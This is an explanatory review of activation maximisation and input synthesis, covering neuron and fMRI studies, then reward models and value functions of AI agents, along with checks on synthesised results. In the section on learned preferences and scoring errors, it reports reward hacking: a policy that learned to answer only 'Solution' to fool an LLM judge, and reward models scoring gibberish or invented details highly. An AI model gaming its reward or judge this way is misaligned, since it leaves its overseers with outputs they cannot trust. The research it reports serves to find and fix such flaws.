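For the main comparison, the team built a linear model by removing the nonlinearities from the shared layers of the same network and retraining it. They then used this model to synthesise the best image for each neuron again. They also tested the best Gabor pattern, a patch of parallel stripes that fades at the edges, which textbooks describe as the preferred stimulus of V1 neurons. They also searched 5,000 new photographs for the best patch of the same size as the synthesised image.

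| Compared with | Neurons | Most exciting input stronger | Significantly stronger | Significantly weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best image for the linear model | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor pattern | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best photograph patch | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| Whole photograph containing that patch | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The comparison with Gabor patterns contradicts a long-standing idea about which images these neurons respond to most strongly. Many of the synthesised images contained corners, checkerboards or curved strokes instead of stripes. The best photograph patches looked very similar to the synthesised images, so these features are unlikely to be artefacts of the network.

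The advantage over the linear model is probably smaller for V1 neurons in general, because the team didn't sample neurons at random. They started with the neurons that both models predicted well and picked the 150 in each mouse for which the nonlinear network outperformed the linear one by the most.

### Driving one site while holding the others down

In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) ran a similar loop on macaque monkeys. They recorded from V4, an area midway along the brain's pathway for recognising objects. Because one electrode can pick up several neurons, they refer to neural sites rather than single neurons. They report that synthesised images pushed sites beyond their naturally occurring activity, and that they could control sites independently, though not perfectly, even when the sites responded to the same part of the visual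 field.

An earlier conference paper, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2018), *Neural Population Control via Deep ANN Image Synthesis*, describes the two objectives and gives results for two monkeys. The network was AlexNet, an image classifier, with fixed weights. A regression from its third convolutional layer predicted each site's response, using data from 640 images of objects on unrelated backgrounds.

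Let $f_t(x)$ be the predicted response of the target site. The first objective, "stretch", simply maximises it:

$$\max_x\; f_t(x).$$

The second, "one-hot population", maximises it while keeping every other site at its baseline $b_j$, the predicted response to the noise image from which the search starts. The paper states this constraint in words. With a penalty, it becomes

$$\max_x\; f_t(x) - \kappa\sum_{j\neq t}\bigl(f_j(x)-b_j\bigr)^2,$$

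which has the same form as raising one angle of a head-pose network while holding the others. The second objective is more informative about the target site, because an image that excites every site may contain little more than strong contrast.

| Result for 62 reliable sites | Stretch | One-hot population |
|---|---|---|
| Search found no image predicted to beat noise | 3 | 21 |
| Recorded response above the highest for any of the 640 images | 41 (66%) | 19 (31%) |

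The gap between the two objectives may be smaller than it looks. For "stretch", Bashivan and colleagues made five images per site and counted a success if any of them beat the natural maximum, but for the population objective they ran the search only once per site. The second row also gives only the target's response, and the evidence that the other sites became quieter is limited to examples.

The natural maximum is fairly easy to beat, because it depends on how many images the experimenters try. In the mouse study, the network predicted that only 0.04% of photographs would produce more than three quarters of the response to the most exciting input. If V4 were similar, a set of 640 images would usually contain none. Beating the best of 640 images therefore shows that the search works, but it is only weak evidence that the result is close to the strongest possible response.

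### Small changes to natural images

The search can also start from a photograph. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, did this for the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the same pathway. On the first day, they recorded a monkey's neural responses to natural images, typically at ten sites. Overnight, they fitted a network to these responses and used it to alter a new set of photographs. On the second day, they showed the monkey both versions of each photograph.

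They measured success by splitting the change in the population's responses into two parts. Let $\Delta$ be the list of changes, one for each site, and $u$ the desired direction of change, with length 1. Then

$$\Delta = (u\cdot\Delta)\,u + \bigl[\Delta-(u\cdot\Delta)\,u\bigr].$$

The first part is the intended effect and the second is the side effect. For example, if the aim is to raise the response at only the first of two sites and the responses change by $(3, 1)$, the intended effect is 3 and the side effect is 1.

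In one experiment, they targeted three sites in turn. The first fired 54 to 294 times a second for the original photographs and averaged 514 for the altered ones. The second fired 78 to 223 times a second for the originals and averaged 252 for the altered ones. The third fired 27 to 164 times a second for the originals and averaged 152 for the altered ones, a large increase but still below its maximum for the originals.

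Gaziv and colleagues then tested directions that combined several sites, in four experiments on three monkeys. The intended effect averaged 2.7 standard deviations of the normal variation in responses. Their figures imply a side effect of about 1.1 standard deviations for a single image, and half that after averaging over images, because side effects in opposite directions cancel.

The network ranked the directions roughly correctly by how far the responses could be pushed along them, but it overestimated the size of the effect and underestimated the side effects. Gaziv and colleagues attribute this to a remaining mismatch between network and brain. The search probably adds to the overestimate. Suppose three images would all produce a response of 10, and the network predicts 7, 10 and 13. Its average error is zero, but a search for the highest prediction picks the third image, whose actual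 response is 3 lower than predicted. The same bias can affect any regression model, which is a good reason to trust the order of synthesised inputs more than their exact predicted values.

These altered photographs control the neurons, but comparing one with its original would reveal little about what a site generally responds to. The changes are nearly invisible, differ from photograph to photograph and depend strongly on the target. The network also predicted that no single pattern, added to every photograph, would have the desired effect on average.

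### Synthesising images for whole brain regions

Experimenters can rarely place electrodes in a healthy person's brain, but they can use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain a very large number of neurons. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Matthew Shinkle and Mark Lescroart used fMRI recordings of six people who had watched two hours of short film clips.

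They ran the clips through Inception V3, a network trained to classify photographs, and collected its activations from 21 layers. They shrank each layer to roughly 5,000 features or fewer, which left about 78,000 in total. They then used ridge regression to predict each voxel's response from these features:

$$\hat\beta = (X^\top X + \alpha I)^{-1}X^\top y.$$

Here $X$ contains the features at each time point, $y$ the voxel's responses and $\hat\beta$ the fitted weights. The scans provide one measurement every two seconds, or about 3,600 in two hours. There are far more weights than measurements, so many combinations of weights would fit the training data perfectly. The term $\alpha I$ penalises large weights and so selects one solution. They chose $\alpha$ separately for each voxel, from 15 values between 1 and $10^{10}$, by testing the predictions on held-out parts of the data.

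#### Contrast weights

Most visual regions respond to some of the same things, such as strong contrast. To find what is distinctive about a region, Shinkle and Lescroart changed its weights before the search:

1. Standardise the weights by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, which gives $z$.
2. Subtract $\bar z$, the average of these standardised weights over the five regions in the study. For a single voxel, use the average over all cortical voxels instead.
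3. Divide the result by its length, so that the gradient has a similar scale for every region.

The search then maximises

$$s(x) = \frac{z-\bar z}{\lVert z-\bar z\rVert}\cdot h(x),$$

where $h(x)$ contains the network features for image $x$.

Suppose, for example, that there are only two regions and three features: contrast, eyes and straight edges. The face region has the weights $(4, 3, 0)$ and the scene region has $(4, 0, 3)$. After the three steps, the face region's weights are $(0, 0.71, -0.71)$. The search therefore adds eyes, ignores contrast and removes straight edges.

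Both changes can mislead a reader. The face region responds to contrast more than to anything else, but the image does not show this. Straight edges have no effect on the face region, and the search removes them only because the scene region responds to them. Contrast weights are right for finding how regions differ, but the resulting image is no longer the region's most exciting input. The score $s$ also has no unit, so the analyst must run the original model on the finished image to get a predicted response.

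#### Five regions and new participants

The search ran for 2,500 iterations in Fourier space, with small random shifts, rotations and changes of scale. The seed was random noise according to the main text, but a uniform grey image according to the supplement. The five target regions were V3, an early visual area; the lateral occipital area (LO), which responds to objects; and regions that respond to faces (FFA), bodies (EBA) and scenes (RSC).

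Shinkle and Lescroart showed the images to two people in the scanner. In each person, four of the five regions responded more strongly to their own images than to those made for any other region. If the images had no targeted effect, each region would have a one in five chance of showing this pattern. Assuming the regions are independent, the chance of at least four doing so in one person would be below 1%. The results for individual regions were weaker, with a significant difference for EBA, FFA and RSC in the first person but only for FFA in the second.

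They then made new images from the average predictions for four people and showed them to four others. Again, four regions responded most to the images made for them. The difference was significant for V3, EBA and FFA but not for RSC. This is a valuable check because an image that exploited noise in one person's scans would be unlikely to work on someone else.

The study compared the synthesised images only with one another. Its results therefore show that the images are selective, but not whether an image made for the face region excites it more than an ordinary photograph of a face would.

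Shinkle and Lescroart also made images for single voxels outside the established regions. Some of these images, made for voxels just behind a known scene region, contained shapes like upright bodies. No one had reported a response to bodies there before, and they say the finding still needs experimental testing. This is a sensible use of the method, since an image can suggest where to run the next experiment.

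### One neuron, many exciting images

A single best image can give too narrow an idea of what a neuron responds to. In the 2019 mouse study, searches from different noise images led to the same result. The team took this as a sign that the chosen neurons had few obvious invariances, which are changes to the image that leave the response high. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), some of whom had worked on the earlier study, have since found in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* that many V1 neurons respond strongly to a whole family of images.

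The two findings are compatible. If one image is slightly better than all its neighbours, searches from many seeds can end there, even if thousands of other images are almost as good. Ding and colleagues therefore searched for 20 images at once and rewarded differences between them. For each neuron, they minimised

$$\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20}\max\!\left(0.85-\frac{r_i}{r_{\max}},\,0\right) - \lambda\min_{i\neq j} d(x_i,x_j),$$

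where $r_i$ is the predicted response to image $x_i$, $r_{\max}$ the predicted response to the most exciting input and $d$ the distance between two images in pixel space. The first term falls to zero once every image reaches 85% of the maximum. The second pushes the two most similar images apart.

Using the average distance instead of the smallest would favour clusters. For example, if four images lie on a line from 0 to 1, with two at each end, their average distance is 0.67, but the set contains only two distinct images. Spacing them evenly lowers the average to 0.56 but raises the smallest distance from 0 to 0.33.

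Ding and colleagues showed these images to the mice and recorded 500 neurons. On average, the images produced 75% of the response to each neuron's most exciting input, somewhat below the predicted 85%. To test whether any image close to the most exciting input would work as well, they made two sets of controls that were even closer to it. Synthetic images that differed from it in random directions produced 55% of the response to the family, and photograph patches produced 63%. A simple classifier could use the activity of the V1 population to tell pairs of images in a family apart with a median accuracy of 80%, so the mice could probably tell them apart too.

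#### A fixed pattern next to a movable texture

In many of these neurons, one part of the receptive field, the area of the image to which the neuron responds, needed a fixed pattern. The other part needed a particular texture, but almost any section of it would do. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance. To test it, they built new images that followed this rule. These produced 86% of the response to the original family of images, compared with 31% for images made from a movable texture alone.

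A single most exciting input contains the fixed pattern and one section of the texture. An analyst could not tell from it that the neuron needs the exact pattern on one side but tolerates changes in the texture on the other.

Finding these families in photographs would be difficult. The network predicted that only 0.006% of 41 million patches would reach 85% of the maximum. Only 37% of neurons had more than 20 such patches, and those patches were less varied than the synthesised images.

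The live tests mostly used neurons with unusually varied families, though a check on randomly chosen neurons gave similar results. An analyst could adapt the same objective to a target value by replacing its first term with the squared error.

### Fitting networks to existing scans

Testing synthesised images on the brain itself is expensive, and recent work does not always do it. Khosla and Wehbe (2026), in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, used an existing collection of fMRI scans in which people viewed thousands of photographs each. They trained networks from random weights to predict voxel responses in four regions, rather than starting with a network trained to classify images. The training data came from four people and about 35,000 photographs.

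Khosla and Wehbe then synthesised images for individual voxels from noise, without any prior. Images for the face region contained overlapping circles that looked vaguely like faces. Those for a region linked to written words contained curves and lines like parts of letters, and those for the scene region RSC resembled windows. An image generator made the results much easier to recognise, but they left it out of the main analysis because a generator can add objects common in its training data. They suspect that this explains why an earlier study found many dogs in images synthesised for the face region. The photographs used to train that study's models included 120 breeds of dog but had no category for people.

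Khosla and Wehbe did not test the images on people but relied on other evidence, including a second analysis of the networks using photographs with every object outlined and labelled. For each voxel, they measured how much the parts of a photograph that activated it overlapped with the labelled objects. In the network for the face region, the best match was "head". Where they could compare this measure with separate scans of the same people viewing faces, the two correlated at about 0.6 to 0.7.

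They also trained a network for the face region without any photographs that contained people. Most of its voxels still responded best to heads, although the match was weaker. The images synthesised for two of the voxels turned into concentric circles, and earlier experiments had found that concentric patterns strongly activate the face region. This agreement is encouraging, but showing the new images to people would be a much more direct test.

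### Predicting a response and computing it

When a synthesised image excites its target neuron as predicted, the network has passed a test outside its training data. This is stronger evidence than accuracy on more photographs, because the search selects for inputs with extreme predictions, including any that are wrong. It supports the claim that the network can predict the neuron's responses to new kinds of images, at least for images like the ones tested.

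A separate claim is that the network computes its output in the way the brain does. The same test gives little support for this. Consider two ways to compute the size of a number regardless of its sign:

$$|x| = \max(0,x)+\max(0,-x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad |x| = \sqrt{x^2}.$$

The first formula resembles two neurons with opposite preferences that both feed a third, but the second has no such parts. The two formulas give the same output for every input, so they have the same gradient wherever one exists and the same most exciting inputs. No experiment that compares only inputs and outputs could distinguish them.

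Real networks match less closely, but the same problem arises. The networks that Khosla and Wehbe trained on brain responses predicted new responses about as well as AlexNet, which had been trained to classify a million photographs. They note that many networks can be consistent with the same brain data, and that accurate prediction reveals only a limited amount about how the brain represents images. When Ding and colleagues replaced their network with one of a different design, they got very similar families of images. This makes it more credible that the families reflect a property of the neurons, but it also means that we cannot tell from the images which design is closer to the brain.

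Some uses of a model don't require understanding how it works, such as controlling neurons or choosing which images to show in the next experiment. MIT News quotes a member of the V4 team as saying, "Whether you understand how the model works or not, it's already useful".

Evidence about how the brain computes a response has to come from inside the brain. Ding and colleagues used a dataset that combines recordings from a mouse's visual cortex with a detailed map of the connections between its neurons. They tested a classic theory that neurons become more invariant by combining inputs from less invariant ones. For 706 connected pairs, they measured how much more varied the receiving neuron's family of images was than the sending neuron's. On a scale where 0 represents an ideal neuron without invariance and 1 a classic invariant neuron, the average increase was 0.16, compared with 0.14 for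 nearby pairs without a connection. The difference is statistically significant but small, and the pairs involve only 19 sending neurons, so the result supports the theory only modestly. The test required the connection map as well as the synthesised images.

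## Reward models and value functions

Neuroscientists can test a synthesised image by showing it to the animal whose neuron they modelled. Analysts can run similar tests on value functions and reward models, two kinds of network that guide AI systems. A value function estimates how much reward an agent, such as a program that plays a video game, will collect from its current situation onwards. A reward model scores a response, usually written by a language model, to a prompt. Both output a single number that developers use to train other systems, which can then pick up its errors. An analyst can check a value function by letting the agent play on, and a reward model by asking people which responses they prefer.

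### What the two numbers mean

A value function estimates

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\bigr],$$

where $s$ is the current state, $r_t$ the reward $t$ steps later, and $\gamma$ a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Developers usually train it by regression, although *Stop Regressing* (2024) proposes classification instead. The output has the same unit as the reward. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, studied an agent for CoinRun, a game whose only reward is a fixed bonus for reaching a coin. The value is therefore the probability of success, reduced for delay. With their $\gamma$ of 0.999, a coin that the agent is certain to reach in 100 steps is worth about 0.905 of the bonus.

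Reward models usually learn from comparisons. People see two responses to the same prompt $q$ and choose the better one. The most common type, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the scores $r$ of the two responses into a probability:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\bigl(r(q,y_1) - r(q,y_2)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, only the gap between scores matters, so a single score has no meaning as a probability. Scores of 3 and 1 give a probability of 0.88 that the first response is preferred, and so do scores of 103 and 101. If the training data contain only comparisons within a prompt, each prompt can have its own zero point, so a score of 5 for a poem and 3 for a recipe does not show that the poem is the better response. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that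 the theory does not restrict comparisons to a single prompt. Including comparisons across prompts would help to put the scores on a common scale.

An arbitrary zero point makes no difference to a search that simply raises the score, but it does matter for a target value. A target of 0.5 is meaningful for CoinRun's value function, but for a reward model the target has to be relative to a reference response $y_0$ to the same prompt:

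$$\bigl(r(q,y) - r(q,y_0) - \Delta\bigr)^2.$$

With $\Delta = 2.2$, the target is a response that the model predicts people will prefer to $y_0$ about 90% of the time. The analyst can instead maximise $\log\sigma(r(q,y)-r(q,y_0))$, whose gradient shrinks as this predicted probability approaches 1, as it does in a two-class classifier.

### States that an agent rates high or low

Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, synthesised states for agents that play Atari games or drive a simulated car. Many of these agents estimate a separate value for each action, which allows several objectives:

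- To find states in which a particular action looks good, maximise the value of that action.
- To find states with no good way out, minimise the highest action value.
- To find states in which every action looks good, maximise the lowest action value.
- To find states in which the choice matters most, maximise the gap between the highest and lowest values.

The gap between the values of different actions is often the most informative quantity for understanding behaviour. If two actions are worth 90 and 89, the game is going well but the choice between them hardly matters. If they are worth 5 and −5, the choice matters a great deal.

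Only one action has the highest value at any moment, so Rupprecht and colleagues replace the maximum with a smooth version,

$$\frac{\sum_i q_i e^{\beta q_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta q_k}},$$

where the $q_i$ are the action values. For values of 1 and 3, it gives 2.76 with $\beta = 1$ and 2.995 with $\beta = 3$. The gradient then takes every action into account, with most weight on the best ones.

Rupprecht and colleagues first tried ordinary activation maximisation on the Atari agents, with total variation, blurring, jitter, rotation, scaling and cropping, but the images looked nothing like the games. They therefore trained an image generator on 10,000 frames and searched its latent code instead. A standard generator tends to leave out small objects such as the ball in Pong, so they gave more weight to the pixels that most affected the agent. They also penalised any difference between the agent's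 outputs for a real frame and for its reconstruction.

One test of the generator had the agents play while seeing only reconstructed frames. In Pong, the average score stayed at 14, whereas with a standard generator it was −8. In Q*bert, the score fell from 64 to 31, so the reconstructions lacked something the agent used, and synthesised states for that game are less trustworthy.

In Seaquest, the player controls a submarine that must surface for air. Searches that maximised the value of each action often produced states with very little oxygen, even for actions other than going up. This suggested that the agent had not learned to surface in time. Rupprecht and colleagues watched it play and confirmed that it died mainly from suffocation.

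The driving agent was trained in a simulation where pedestrians crossed the road carefully. A search for states in which the agent predicted little future reward produced scenes with other cars, traffic lights and junctions, but no imminent collisions with people. In a second simulation, where pedestrians looked at their phones, the agent ran people over.

The absence of pedestrians would have been weak evidence without that second simulation. The generator learned from the agent's experience, which probably included few near-collisions with pedestrians, so it may have been unable to produce one. In that case the search could not have found such a state even if the agent had rated it very low.

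### CoinRun and the diversity hypothesis

Hilton and colleagues had similar trouble with CoinRun. Their network takes a single image of 64 by 64 pixels and outputs a value and the probabilities of nine actions. Beyond the first layer, gradient-based visualisation produced only featureless clouds of colour. They changed the jitter, penalised extreme colours, tried other objectives and directions, and retrained the network with randomly generated graphics or added noise. None of this noticeably improved the images.

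Their explanation is that CoinRun requires little visual ability, so an agent can recognise a coin or a buzzsaw from a small configuration of pixels. Such shortcuts work on game images, but respond unpredictably in the much larger space of images that a search starting from noise explores.

They used real game images instead:

1. Run a few thousand observations through the network and record the activations in a hidden layer.
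2. Compute how much each activation contributes to the value.
3. Group the channels into a few directions with non-negative matrix factorisation, a method that approximates a table of numbers as a sum of non-negative parts.
4. For each direction, show the image patches that activate it most.

The directions corresponded to objects such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies. Hilton and colleagues used them to trace individual errors in the value function. In one case, the predicted value jumped from 95% to 98% because the network misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin.

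They also tested the buzzsaw direction by removing it from the network's weights. The agent then failed 12.76% of levels because of buzzsaws, up from 0.37%, while other failures hardly changed. But when they made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it failed 32.2% of levels because of them. The network must therefore have other ways to detect buzzsaws, which the image patches had not revealed.

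Training on many different game levels was essential for finding such directions. This led to the diversity hypothesis, which says that interpretable features tend to arise if and only if the training data are diverse enough at the relevant level of abstraction. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects but not their appearance, and the interpretable features were at the level of objects. The test of the hypothesis used two networks for each of several numbers of training levels, and two researchers judged how many features made sense. The table gives averages.

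| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The judgements were subjective. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher found 53% of the features interpretable and the other found 9%. The researchers could also sometimes guess the number of levels, and they stopped once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven". The random graphics also failed to improve the synthesised images, which counts against a simple version of the hypothesis.

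Later work on CoinRun has not settled the question. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares five kinds of agent using attribution maps and reconstructed images, but does not use activation maximisation. Koch, Langosco and colleagues found that CoinRun agents can learn to move right instead of seeking the coin. A synthesised image is unlikely to reveal this because the rule concerns the agent's actions, not a simple visual feature.

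### Scoring every one-word answer

Text consists of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so a search cannot change it gradually. The molecular strings had the same problem. If the response is short enough, the analyst can try every possibility instead of searching.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, studied ten openly available reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They fixed the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the response. Reward models built on Meta's Llama 3 language models have about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000. Unlike gradient ascent, this method needs no seed or step size and is certain to find the highest score, along with the lowest and every score in between.

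The zero point is arbitrary, and the average score ranged from about −30 in one model to 17 in another. The rankings also differed, even between two models from the same developer. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to words like "love", "wonder" and "hope", while the one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest. The lowest-scoring items were mostly violent words and slurs in the Gemma model, and mostly fragments of computer code in the Llama model.

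Both models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suggest that these words appear mostly in rejected responses in the training data. If so, the models have learned to penalise the words themselves, even where they are harmless.

Several patterns held across models:

- Scores were skewed, with most tokens low and a few far above the rest.
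- "Best" and "worst" were not opposites. Code scored low as an answer to both questions, and evasive answers such as "depends" scored high on both.
- Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. After allowing for how positive the words were, this was significant in two to eight of the ten models, depending on the prompt.

They also compared the models' rankings with those from a website where over 12,000 people had ranked things and concepts in pairs. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, the models' rankings correlated with one another at 0.55 on average but with people's at only 0.29. People ranked "Universe" first, while its average rank in the models was 320. Some disagreement is expected because the website's users are not a representative sample and also saw pictures.

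Restricting answers to one token is a serious limitation, because few interesting questions have one-word answers and a word by itself lacks the context that makes it appropriate or offensive. Reward models also learn mainly from full responses, so a bare fragment of code is probably far from anything in the training data. Trying every token avoids local maxima, but the reward model may still be extrapolating when it scores them.

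Scoring every two-token answer with Gemma's vocabulary would take about 66 billion evaluations. For answers longer than one token, Christian and colleagues instead swapped one token at a time, using the gradient to choose which swaps to try. The results were often ungrammatical. On one model, "LOVE" scored about 4.6 alone and 9.0 between double asterisks, which mark bold type. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap means people would prefer the bold version about 99% of the time, which is hard to believe.

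A follow-up study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), traced some of the differences to the underlying language models. Across 54 prompts, Llama-based reward models favoured words about individual achievement, while Gemma-based ones favoured words about relationships. When the researchers trained both kinds on identical comparisons, the gap narrowed, but it closed only with about 100,000 comparisons or more. A high-scoring word may therefore reflect the underlying language model more than the preferences of the people who compared responses.

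### Learned preferences and scoring errors

A response can score highly because it has qualities people liked in the training data, or because it exploits an error in the reward model. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) reports that leading reward models can score gibberish above meaningful answers. The score alone doesn't show which is the case. The analyst also needs to know whether a feature of the high-scoring response raises the scores of ordinary responses, and whether people agree that it improves those responses.

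In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) rewrite responses so that each pair differs mainly in one feature, then measure the average difference in score. They count a feature as a bias if it raises the score but a separate language model, standing in for human judgement, prefers the version without it. In a leading reward model, they found that putting three spaces between words often raised the score. Adding invented details about fictitious events raised it by 2.5 on average, although the judging model preferred the version with those details only 16% of the time.

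Bold type raised the score by 0.4 points on a broad mixture of prompts, compared with 4.4 points when applied to "LOVE", though the two studies used different reward models. A feature can thus affect the score of a synthesised response much more than it affects the scores of ordinary ones.

Human judgements can show that an apparent bias in a reward model is partly justified. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), reward models preferred responses with lists 89.5% of the time, but people mostly preferred them too, and the models' choices differed from the human majority's in only about 15% of cases. For jargon and vague claims, they differed in more than 50% of cases.

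Some errors become apparent only when another system exploits them. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed because the model had learned to answer with only a phrase such as "Solution". The language model that judged its answers often marked these as correct, and some judges accepted a single colon. These judges answer yes or no instead of giving a score, but the weakness is similar. Adding 20,000 contentless answers, marked as wrong, to a judge's training data reduced such mistakes to nearly zero.

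Having people judge every synthesised response is expensive, so researchers also use automatic checks. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) looks for responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores low. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) measures how unfamiliar a response is. In one example, a long but wrong solution to a mathematics problem scored higher than 99.8% of responses, but the unfamiliarity measure flagged it as unlike the training data. Two reward models that share a base model may have inherited the same bias, so agreement between them is less reassuring.

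## Checking a result before drawing conclusions from it

Suppose a search produces a face for which an age network predicts 60. The prediction alone is not evidence that the face is informative, because the search was designed to find any image that produces that prediction. The image may contain noise that no other network responds to, or lie far outside the training data. Its most striking feature may come from an image generator used in the search rather than from the age network, and other images that produce the same prediction may look completely different. Even if the image accurately shows what the network uses, readers can mistake this for a fact about ageing.

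Most of the evidence on these failures comes from image classifiers. The main exception is work on regression models of living brains, such as *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*.

### Noise that only one network responds to

A search can reach its target through thousands of tiny pixel changes that happen to suit one network's weights. *Probing the Probes* (2025) compares the resulting artefacts with those in adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. If the search starts from a photograph, the result can still look like a convincing face even when invisible noise of this kind produces most of the predicted age.

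Such noise usually depends on the exact position of the pixels, so shifting the image by a pixel or two, or blurring it slightly, tends to change the prediction sharply. This change is hard to interpret without making the same alteration to real examples. Blurring a photograph of an old person removes wrinkles and may lower the predicted age by several years, even though the photograph contains no such noise. Shifting is also a weak test if the search used random shifts, because the search selected an image whose prediction changes little when it is shifted. An alteration that was not part of the search is then a better test.

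A second check is to run the image through another network, because an image can score highly on the original network and still be unrecognisable to others. When Fel and colleagues did this with six other classifiers, they recognised most of the images that MACO had made from ResNetV2, but only 20% to 64% of those from the older Fourier method. Görgün and colleagues used CLIP to check images that DeepInversion had made from the classifier DenseNet121. DenseNet121 recognised all of these images, but CLIP recognised only 10% of them, compared with 71% of real photographs.

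The second network should differ from the first in its design and, if possible, in its training data, since two similar networks can respond to the same noise. For a regression model, the result is a difference in the output's unit, such as years, which the analyst needs to compare with how much the two networks disagree on real examples. This comparison matters for Ha and Bender's altered photographs, on which their second age network disagreed with the first by several times the tolerance of the search.

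An image that fails these checks is poor evidence about what the network predicts for ordinary photographs. The network still predicts 60 for that image, though, and an engineer worried about deliberate tampering would want to know that.

### Extrapolation

Extrapolation is easy to recognise when the predicted age is 260, but harder when the prediction is an ordinary 60 and only the input is unusual. One way to detect it is to compare the network's internal activations for that input with those for real examples that have similar predictions.

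Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues made such a comparison for Inception-V1, an image classifier, in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023). They synthesised images for its output neurons with the method from *Feature Visualization*. In each layer, they measured the rank correlation between the activations for a synthesised image and those for photographs of the same class. They rescaled the result so that 0 was the typical similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 was the similarity between photographs of the same class.

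The synthesised images scored close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the layers. An image made for "cat" was no more similar to cat photographs there than a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the images do not explain how the network processes natural images, and recommend using them to explore ideas but not to confirm them. The test covered only one synthesis method on one classifier, but the result is still worrying because differences in the middle layers are hard to dismiss as a matter of colour or fine texture.

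#### The reply in Prototype Generation

Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, responded with a method whose images activate a classifier much as photographs do. They optimise the pixels directly instead of using a Fourier transform. First they adjust a noise image until the network assigns all classes about equal probability. Then they raise the score of one class while penalising differences between neighbouring pixels and randomly scaling, shifting and rotating the image.

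They tested 11 classes on two networks and compared activations with the average over 100 photographs of the class. The table shows the rank correlations, averaged over all layers.

| Compared with the class average | ResNet-18 | Inception-V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesised images | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photographs of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photographs of other classes | 0.41 | 0.40 |

The synthesised images come out as more typical than real photographs. This can happen because every photograph has a background and other details of its own that move it away from the average, and a synthesised image can leave these out.

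The result shows that activation maximisation can pass the test. It is weaker evidence that the images are trustworthy, because Tagade and Rumbelow had chosen their random transformations by trying 125 combinations and keeping the one with the highest rank correlation. They did this on ResNet-18 with only the goldfish class, which was not among the 11 test classes, but they still tuned for the measure they report, so it is no longer an independent check. Görgün and colleagues give another reason for caution. In the second-to-last layer of a classifier, DeepInversion's images of five dog breeds fell into the right clusters, next to real photographs, but it was hard to see a dog in them.

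#### Applying the test to a regression model

A regression model has no classes, so the analyst has to define the comparison groups by prediction. For a target of 60, one group could be photographs with predictions between 58 and 62, and the other photographs with predictions around 30. The second group's predictions should not be too close to the target, because photographs predicted at 55 and 60 may produce such similar activations that the 0 and 1 points of the scale nearly coincide.

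The last hidden layer can cause the same problem. If its activations have collapsed onto a line, the units are in the same order for predictions of 30 and 60, as long as both are above the output's constant term, so the rank correlation is 1 in both cases. An earlier layer is better for the comparison. The collapsed layer can still be useful, because real examples lie close to the line. A synthesised input whose activations lie far from it is unlike the training data, even if its prediction is ordinary.

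### One optimum standing for many

Several seeds can reveal that many different inputs satisfy the objective, though seeds that agree do not prove that there is only one. A more basic difficulty is that a maximum and a minimum say little about the values in between. Two linear models illustrate this, with both inputs confined to the range from 0 to 1:

$$f(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 + 10 \qquad\text{and}\qquad g(x) = 6x_1 + x_2 + 10.$$

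Both $f$ and $g$ have their minimum of 10 at $(0,0)$ and their maximum of 17 at $(1,1)$, but $f$ is 13 at $(1,0)$ and $g$ is 16 there. Someone who knew only the two extremes could not tell whether the output at $(1,0)$ was closer to the minimum or the maximum.

Geirhos and colleagues proved much more general results of this kind. Suppose an analyst knows a function's minimum and maximum values and the exact inputs that produce them, and wants to predict its output for any other input. Guessing halfway between the two values is never wrong by more than half the range. For neural networks in general, no method that uses the two extremes can guarantee a smaller error. This holds even if the analyst also knows that the function only rises or that it consists of linear pieces.

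The theorems assume an output between 0 and 1. A regression model whose inputs have a fixed range normally has a bounded output too, which can be rescaled to between 0 and 1 without affecting the argument. If an age network's predictions ranged from 10 to 90 over all possible images, the guarantee would be only that an estimate of 50 is wrong by at most 40 years.

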